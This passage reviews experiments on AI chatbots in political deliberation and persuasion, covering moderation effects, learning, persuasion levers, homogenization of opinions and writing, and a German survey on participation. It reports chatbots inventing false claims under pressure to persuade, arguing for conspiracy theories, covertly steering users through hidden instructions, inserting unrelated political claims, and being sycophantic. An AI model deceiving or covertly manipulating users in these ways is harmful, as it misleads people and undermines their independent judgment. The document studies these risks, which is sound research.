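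Transcripts could help to decide between these explanations. If sycophancy is responsible, people's views should become more extreme mainly when the chatbot gives them mostly arguments for their own side. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. But users influence what a chatbot writes, and someone who is already having doubts may invite more objections. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) argues more generally that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, but not the effect of what is said in it. For example, a therapist and an internet troll will have very different conversations with the same rude chatbot. A better test would fix the arguments in advance and randomly vary how many of them oppose the user's view.

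### Asking for reasons

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 people on deliberation.io, whose "Socratic" chatbot asks users questions to get them to spell out the arguments for their position. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes the platform as already in use by the city of Washington, D.C. In the first experiment, people with extreme views on restricting gun ownership on mental health grounds moderated their views more after a Socratic dialogue than after writing down their thoughts on their own, talking to an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or using one that corrected their grammar.

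The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with the grammar corrector on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more money to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which makes it less likely that they were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

People moderated their views even after listing arguments for them. An analysis of the transcripts suggests that the questions led them to consider other perspectives, but that the quality of their arguments did not improve. Explaining a position may make its gaps more obvious. The effect was largest on abortion, where supporters of the two parties had initially agreed most, and among people who were less confident and had little contact with the other party. It lasted for a month in some cases and hardly spread to issues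 that people had not discussed. These results are modest, but they show that a conversation with a chatbot can moderate views, although the conversations in *DeliberationBench* did not.

### Arguing for and against one's own view

Teachers sometimes have students debate the side they disagree with, and classroom studies have found that this makes opinions less polarized. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. They asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, in either an adversarial debate or a cooperative discussion. The other 58 wrote an essay.

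People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who argued against it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The gap between their opinions of people on the two sides also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more. A likely reason is that people defending their own view heard the opposing case from the chatbot, while those arguing against it heard the chatbot defend what they already believed. People with a chatbot moved further than people who wrote an essay only among those who argued for their own view.

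The tone of the exchange made little difference to people defending their own view. For those arguing the other side, discussion worked better than debate. It improved feelings toward opponents by about a quarter of a standard deviation more, and had similar advantages for empathy and support for democratic norms. Playing devil's advocate may also have a delayed benefit, since these participants scored slightly higher than the essay group on taking other people's perspectives two weeks later. That result came from an unplanned analysis, and the essay group had only ten people.

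Support for democratic norms, however, fell among people who defended their own view against a chatbot, compared with those who defended it in an essay. A conversation also may not be necessary to moderate opinions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* compared a chatbot whose task was to draw people toward the middle on immigration with human persuaders and a fixed text. All three reduced people's distance from the middle by about 10 percentage points.

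### What people learn from chatbots

Gains in knowledge are among the most consistent results of Deliberative Polls, and chatbots can produce them too. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their belief in true and false statements about political issues, researched two randomly chosen issues with a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers work, reports that belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell almost exactly as much with the chatbot as with the search engine. This held for all four issues, and even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive.

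Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, studied two nationally representative American samples. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people without any help, but about as much as people who used Google.

A chatbot may have a bigger advantage when it draws on a reliable source. In *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, California voters answered questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures using either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide. Those with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. Less-informed voters also found it easier to get information, which is directly relevant to the problem of rational ignorance. But participants could use the chatbot or the guide while they answered, so the chatbot may have helped them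 find the information without helping them remember it. Asking them questions a week later, without either tool, would test how much they remembered.

None of these studies compared a chatbot with a Deliberative Poll. Matching a search engine is a lower standard than matching a weekend with briefing materials and experts. Across seven polls, the share of questions participants answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points after such a weekend. *DeliberationBench* did not test its participants' knowledge. Their opinions may have moved in the same direction as those of poll participants because they learned similar facts, or because the chatbots made one side sound more reasonable. A short quiz before and after the conversation would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if the people who learned most also moved most in that direction.

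## Persuasion experiments

The chatbots in *DeliberationBench* had no side to argue for. Anyone who runs an AI moderator or advisor could make it favor a side by adding a sentence to its instructions, and participants might not notice. Experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to change people's minds suggest how much this could change participants' views.

### Facts against conspiracy theories

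Many psychologists thought facts could do little to change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories, since such beliefs seem to meet emotional needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had not been convincing enough. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they had 2,190 believers discuss their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

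The AI might have succeeded for other reasons, such as its tone or people's trust in a seemingly neutral machine. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, the same researchers varied the conversation in eight ways. The effect persisted when the AI gave short answers, when people knew that it aimed to change their minds, and when it offered information without trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, which made no significant difference.

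The AI therefore seems to have persuaded people with factual claims rather than tricks. This is encouraging for deliberation, but people in such a conversation can rarely check whether those claims are true.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the same idea on politics. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

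Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the model and its instructions. For each change, they report how persuasive the chatbots were without it and how much more persuasive it made them.

| Change | Points without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
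| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. The Habermas Machine also uses a second model to choose among its drafts, so whoever controls such a mediator could turn it into a persuader mainly by changing what that model learns to predict.

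Commercial developers can also make a model more persuasive through ordinary training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

Personalization added little, which is surprising given how much people worry about messages tailored to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive conversation either. In the British experiments, however, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The British result probably deserves more weight because of its sample size.

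Instructing the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The number of checkable claims was a much better predictor of persuasiveness, accounting for 44 percent of the variation across all the versions the researchers tested. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

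### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

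The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive options. It would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to six or seven.

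David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiments, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts making claims up. The false claims seem to result from the pressure to produce more claims, and don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may also be avoidable, since training a model to imitate successful conversations raised its accuracy by about five percentage points and left its persuasiveness about the same.

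### Candidates in real elections

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

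The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron reports 1.5 points, while a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports 2.3. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign ads, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

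The largest shift came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Few voters probably had settled views on this issue, as with revenue sharing in New Haven. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Organizers often choose unfamiliar issues for mini-publics because information can make a difference there, but participants would then be especially open to persuasion by a slanted AI.

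In all three countries, chatbots that promoted the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that imbalances in what models "know" could lead to uneven inaccuracies. An AI advisor could then give both sides equal space but argue less accurately for one of them. Experts can't check a chatbot's answers in advance, as they do the briefing materials for a Deliberative Poll, because the chatbot writes them during the conversation.

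### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions everyone would argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

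| Persuader | Average shift in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more claims afterward, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

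The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from 37 to 12 per conversation and it did no better than the coached debaters. A short word limit might therefore be a useful safeguard for an AI moderator. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and organizers of a mini-public would be unlikely to let such a debater argue for a side while running a small group.

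The AI also changed people's behavior. After talking about Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Text chat probably favored the AI, since the canvassers normally talk to people directly and couldn't paste in prepared answers.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

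Participants in these experiments were taking paid surveys. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion studies such enforced exposure. In ordinary life, a company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for politics to come up or raise it uninvited. Raising it uninvited can be obvious, as it was in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics.

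Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot. They built a service much like ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, but participants in one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

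The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the proposal, covert persuasion would have produced a shift of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who encountered the covert argument at least once, which is still only a fifth of the open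 conversation's effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In the large British study of 2025, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40 percent of its initial size, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

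This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly swing an election by adding a few lines to its general-purpose chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about AI in deliberation, where people have come to discuss a policy and the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to be balanced or to present social media favorably. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, and three weeks later 0.10 of that shift remained.

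Users partly noticed even the restrained arguments about basic income. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study. This reaction may deter a company with competitors from slanting its chatbot, but a participant in a mini-public can't switch to another moderator. People may also be less on guard against a chatbot that an official organizer presents as neutral, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are biased. Organizers have one protection against hidden instructions that works well: they can publish what the AI wrote, so that outsiders can put the same questions to other models and look for a consistent slant.

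### Learning and being led

A large change of opinion doesn't show that people have reasoned better about an issue, because the same chatbot can often produce an equally large change in the opposite direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking suggested that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

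Testing both directions makes it possible to separate two effects:

shift due to the instruction = (change when arguing for − change when arguing against) ÷ 2

shift common to both = (change when arguing for + change when arguing against) ÷ 2

The table applies this to two of the experiments, which measured belief from 0 to 100.

| | Arguing for | Arguing against | Due to the instruction | Common to both |
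|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 7.8 | −3.2 |

With the ordinary model, what people came to believe depended almost entirely on which side the researchers told it to argue. Requiring accuracy gave the truth an advantage, partly because the model sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and omitting context. The shift common to both sides isn't a pure measure of truth, since a model may be better at arguing for one side.

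Researchers still need to fact-check the AI's claims, because participants are poor judges of them. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. Asking participants whether they learned something, as many studies of deliberation do, therefore can't replace testing their knowledge.

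The test has to include facts that favor each side, since someone who has heard only one side may know its facts well and none of the other's. Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned as much from a chatbot told to be persuasive as from a search engine, so people can gain knowledge overall even while being steered. A knowledge test would also help to interpret *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. They may have learned of good objections or just become confused.

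How long a change in opinion lasts shows how much it matters, but is a poor sign of learning, since a false belief can last as long as a true one. Five to ten months after the British conversations with AI, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the shift caused by human persuaders was no longer detectable. Most of the changes after the weekend in Dallas also faded, although participants there had heard both sides.

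It would be more informative to test whether a change in opinion survives a competent reply. After ordinary GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot correct its false claims. Belief fell by 15 points, to slightly below its starting level, so the original change had depended on the arguments going unanswered. Part of the fall may have occurred because people heard the correction last. Researchers could control for this by having each person talk to a chatbot on each side of a policy question, in random order, and measuring opinions after both conversations. If people end up with about the same opinions whichever side they heard last, they are probably responding to the arguments.

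## Whether AI makes opinions and arguments more alike

The worry about homogenization is that people who use a few similar models to write and inform themselves will become more alike, either in their opinions or in the arguments they know and how they express them. Opinions and arguments don't have to change together. For example, supporters and opponents of a tax might all cite the same five facts in the same polished style and still vote differently.

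### Texts written with AI help

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Participants rated each proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, such as how confident the writer seemed, without knowing that AI was involved.

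The AI-assisted paragraphs came across as more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly because the AI helped the least confident writers most. Writers also seemed more hopeful and less angry. If an opponent's anger shows what she values, as Sætra argues, people in a deliberation would learn less about each other from such texts.

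However, the writers' opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme with AI help. AI assistance could therefore make a debate more uniform in style while making the public seem more divided to readers.

Participants could have corrected this, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. In a follow-up, warning people about such distortions didn't change how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. In another follow-up, the researchers had the AI write several versions and chose the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own apparent position. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but people preferred the AI's paragraph less often, 49 percent of the time instead of 59, so companies competing for users have little reason to make that change. A simpler option for organizers of a deliberation is to have people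 write a full paragraph before the AI edits it. The distortions were about half as large when the AI rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

These ratings don't show whether people used the same arguments. On that question, *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He, who found that the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. An assistant with more varied suggestions should therefore narrow people's writing less. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the narrowing happens because people who write with AI shift from searching their memory for ideas to judging and extending the ones on the screen. For example, someone writing about rent control might have remembered her sister's eviction, but if the assistant first suggests a sentence about housing supply, she may write about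 that instead.

### From written opinions to held opinions

Writing with an AI assistant can also affect the opinions people later report. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, now a very old model, which the researchers had set to favor one side. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The assistant set against social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced.

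Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, repeated the test with 2,582 people and more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved toward the AI's position. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did, possibly because people adjust their views to fit what they have written.

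People's attitudes can converge toward an AI's position, as the researchers describe, without people becoming more like each other. Suppose an assistant favors a position of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two users start at 2 and 7. If it pulls each of them a tenth of the way toward 8, they end at 2.6 and 7.1, and the distance between them falls from 5 to 4.5. If it moves both up by 0.3, the distance stays at 5. The average rises by about the same amount in both cases. These experiments establish only that AI steers attitudes toward its position. That could also make a population more alike if those furthest from the AI's position move most and most people's assistants lean the same way.

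### How similar the models are

In late 2024, language models leaned the same way on political issues. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with real users' writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and classified the stance of the texts that eight models produced. They then compared the models' mix of stances on each issue, scoring identical mixes 0 and completely different ones 1. Even the least similar pair of models averaged only 0.02. On 17 of 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

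Newer models differ more visibly. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to that year's Swedish election. They sent six models 148,302 requests in total, combining 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks in neutral, positive and negative wordings. They scored the responses to neutral requests from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it) and correlated each model's scores with those of the other five. The average correlation was about 0.8 for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral. GPT's was nearly as high, at 0.77, though it wrote balanced texts much more often. Grok's was 0.63, so companies can evidently build a model that departs from the common pattern. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok averaged −0.46 and the other models +0.83.

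That pattern is less of a concern for users who already have a definite opinion. In the researchers' tests, the models fulfilled at least 97 percent of requests for a text explaining why a proposal was a bad idea, and 83 to 93 percent of requests for one explaining why it was a good idea. The shared tendencies should mostly affect people who ask before making up their minds, which could be nearly everyone in a mini-public on an unfamiliar topic.

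Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) points out that the tests used isolated requests, while a chatbot in everyday use may draw on a user's earlier conversations. That could make its answers more varied across users, but also more sycophantic.

### Chatbot answers and web search

Models might also narrow the range of claims people come across. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways each. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated a measure of diversity that ecologists use for species:

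diversity = e^(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group. Four groups of equal size give a diversity of 4. If one group contains 70 percent of the claims and the other three contain 10 percent each, the diversity is 2.6.

In most model families, diversity has risen since late 2022, and it rises further when a model can consult web pages. But a simple Google search, using at most the top 40 pages, was more diverse than any of the models. It scored 3,110, which is 18.7 percent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7 percent less varied than search, but the two scores imply about 16 percent less. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the extra diversity of web pages could be misinformation.

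Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages, so these figures are more informative about a population than about one person. Suppose three people each read a different page, and each page makes three claims that the others don't. Each person knows three claims, and together they know nine. If they all ask a chatbot and get the same six claims, each knows twice as much, but together they know a third less. That is probably better for someone deciding alone how to vote, but it is worse for a group discussion because the members have nothing new to tell each other.

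### Summaries of public input

AI summaries of public comments may leave out minority views more often than common ones. The most direct evidence is the test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, in which every model represented self-described minority views less well. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) also cites Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) as evidence that models' summaries of diverse opinions are biased. The Habermas Machine did give minorities roughly proportional weight, but in groups of about five. The problem therefore looks real for large consultations, though it is unclear whether human officials summarizing the same comments would do better.

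Proportional weight may also be the wrong goal. Suppose a city receives 1,000 comments on a new bike lane, and 40 of them point out that ambulances use the street. A summary that gives this objection 4 percent of its space may reduce it to half a sentence, and one that lists only the most common points will omit it. How many people mention a reason is a poor guide to how good it is. Researchers should therefore count how many distinct arguments a summary keeps, as well as how many people's positions it includes.

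Omitting a view from a summary changes what officials and other citizens believe the public thinks, even though it doesn't change the minds of those who hold the view. If many cities use similar models, their summaries may all omit the same kinds of views.

### Small biases in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine AI models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the views the posts expressed, usually in the same direction as each other. Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favorable to feminism and abortion rights, but less favorable to atheism.

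To estimate the effect on a society, the researchers extended a model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, everyone's opinion becomes a mixture of where they started and what they read:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of other people's rewritten opinions

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI rewrites every opinion like this:

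rewritten opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the position that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. Suppose everyone in a large network gives everyone else's posts equal weight. On a scale from 0 to 10, half the people start at 2 and the other half at 6. Let λ be 0.2, m be 0.9 and ν be 8. In the first round, the AI raises the average post from 4 to 4.4, so someone who started at 2 moves to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 3.92.

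| | People who started at 2 | People who started at 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| After one round | 3.92 | 4.72 | 4.32 |
| After two rounds | 4.15 | 4.95 | 4.55 |
| Long run with AI | 4.74 | 5.54 | 5.14 |
| Long run without AI | 3.60 | 4.40 | 4.00 |

The AI initially shifts the average post by only 0.4 points, but the average opinion ends up 1.14 points higher. This happens because people absorb the shifted posts and then write new ones from their new positions, which the AI shifts again. When everyone is equally stubborn and the total influence that each person has on others is the same, the long-run effect is

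long-run shift = initial shift × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using rewriting patterns estimated from Gemma 3's edits. When 60 percent of the simulated users had Gemma edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial shift.

The model shows how AI could shift people's opinions in one direction more than how it could make them alike. In the table, the two halves end up 0.8 points apart with or without the AI. They converge because the model assumes that people average each other's opinions. In a less evenly connected network, the AI could also affect the spread of opinions, but the researchers track only the average.

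The size of the shift depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the long-run shift would be 0.36, less than the initial one. Tsirtsis and colleagues try a range of values, but nobody knows which are realistic for issues such as abortion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. Even with little at stake, they kept their answer about two thirds of the time when an AI disagreed.

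The simple rewriting rule also moves supporters and opponents toward the same position, while the British writing experiments found that AI made people seem more extreme. If edits make supporters seem more supportive and opponents more opposed, much of the shift in the average will cancel out and people will see more disagreement than there is. The Twitter simulation doesn't rely on the simple rule, but its rewriting patterns are based on software's scores of the texts, and human readers might perceive the edits differently.

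Different AI tools can also be biased in opposite directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that has Grok explain a post, using 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts defending abortion rights. The researchers traced this bias to one line in which X instructs the model to challenge mainstream narratives. Gemma's edits on the same issue leaned toward abortion rights. People who use several such tools may be somewhat protected from these biases, but a platform that builds one tool into everyone's posts can choose the direction of the bias with one sentence of instructions.

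### AI agents that discuss among themselves

Variety falls fastest in simulations without any people. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), 25 AI agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the general direction of politics for ten rounds. Each agent had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and a starting position, and the two sides were the same size. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, with each rereading and rewriting only its own text.

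The variance in the agents' positions fell by 44 percent even when they were alone. In discussion it fell by 70 to 86 percent, depending on who could read whom, and on average half of the variance was gone by about the third round. Positions became more extreme on average, and in 53 of 108 discussions, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. Instructions designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

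Fadel and colleagues state that their findings concern prompted models, not people. All the agents in a discussion were copies of one small model, so only a few lines of instructions distinguished them. The difference from humans is especially clear in the results for agents alone. In Meta's two forums, the variance in people's answers typically fell by less than a tenth, whether they deliberated or just answered the questionnaire twice. Opinions within the small groups of Deliberative Polls barely converged either. The simulations are a good reason not to use AI agents in place of a mini-public, since the agents would probably reach far more agreement than real citizens would.

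### Why people's opinions have not converged

In *DeliberationBench*, people's opinions did not become more alike after they talked to chatbots, and the spread of opinions rose slightly. This is compatible with the evidence on texts, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same claims. On hearing that a wealth tax would raise billions, one person may see a way to pay for hospitals and another a threat to investment. Users also bring their own questions and opinions to a conversation, while the studies of similarity among models mostly used neutral requests that let the model choose what to emphasize.

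Time could also matter, because in the network model a shared bias passes from person to person, and a ten-minute conversation is too short for that to happen. But longer use won't necessarily produce convergence, since political topics may seldom come up, as in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion. The best evidence that people who consult a chatbot converge comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which few of the tasks were political.

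A study that could settle the question would last at least a year and randomize whole communities, such as student residences or local associations, because members influence each other. In some communities, everyone would use the same AI assistant. In others, members would use a mixture of models with different tendencies. In the remaining communities, members would use ordinary search and write unaided. Participants would regularly write about and discuss public issues, to make sure that politics came up. Every few months, researchers would ask for their opinions and have them list the best arguments on each side without AI help.

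If sharing a model makes people more alike, both the spread of opinions and the number of distinct arguments should fall further in communities that use one assistant than in those that use a mix of assistants. If the model only steers people toward its usual position, the average opinion should move that way while the spread stays about the same. The researchers should also give different models to different single-assistant communities. Otherwise they could miss a result like the one in Colorado, where people became more like their neighbors and less like the people in the next town.

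## Surveys and field use: who takes part when AI is in the room

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had already agreed to take part, usually for pay, so the results can't show who would have stayed away from an event run by AI. A mini-public can represent the population only if many kinds of people accept the invitation. An AI moderator that puts some of them off can distort the outcome before the discussion starts.

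### A survey experiment in Germany

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether AI has this effect. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults, using quotas to match the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, chosen at random from 12 that included selecting participants, summarizing contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behavior. AI did the task in three of the descriptions and humans did it in the other three, with otherwise matching wording. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality through five statements, for example that the process would be fair or that people like them would struggle to be heard.

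With AI, average willingness was 0.30 points lower and expected quality 0.29 points lower. The table gives the share of ratings on the favorable side of the scale.

| | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

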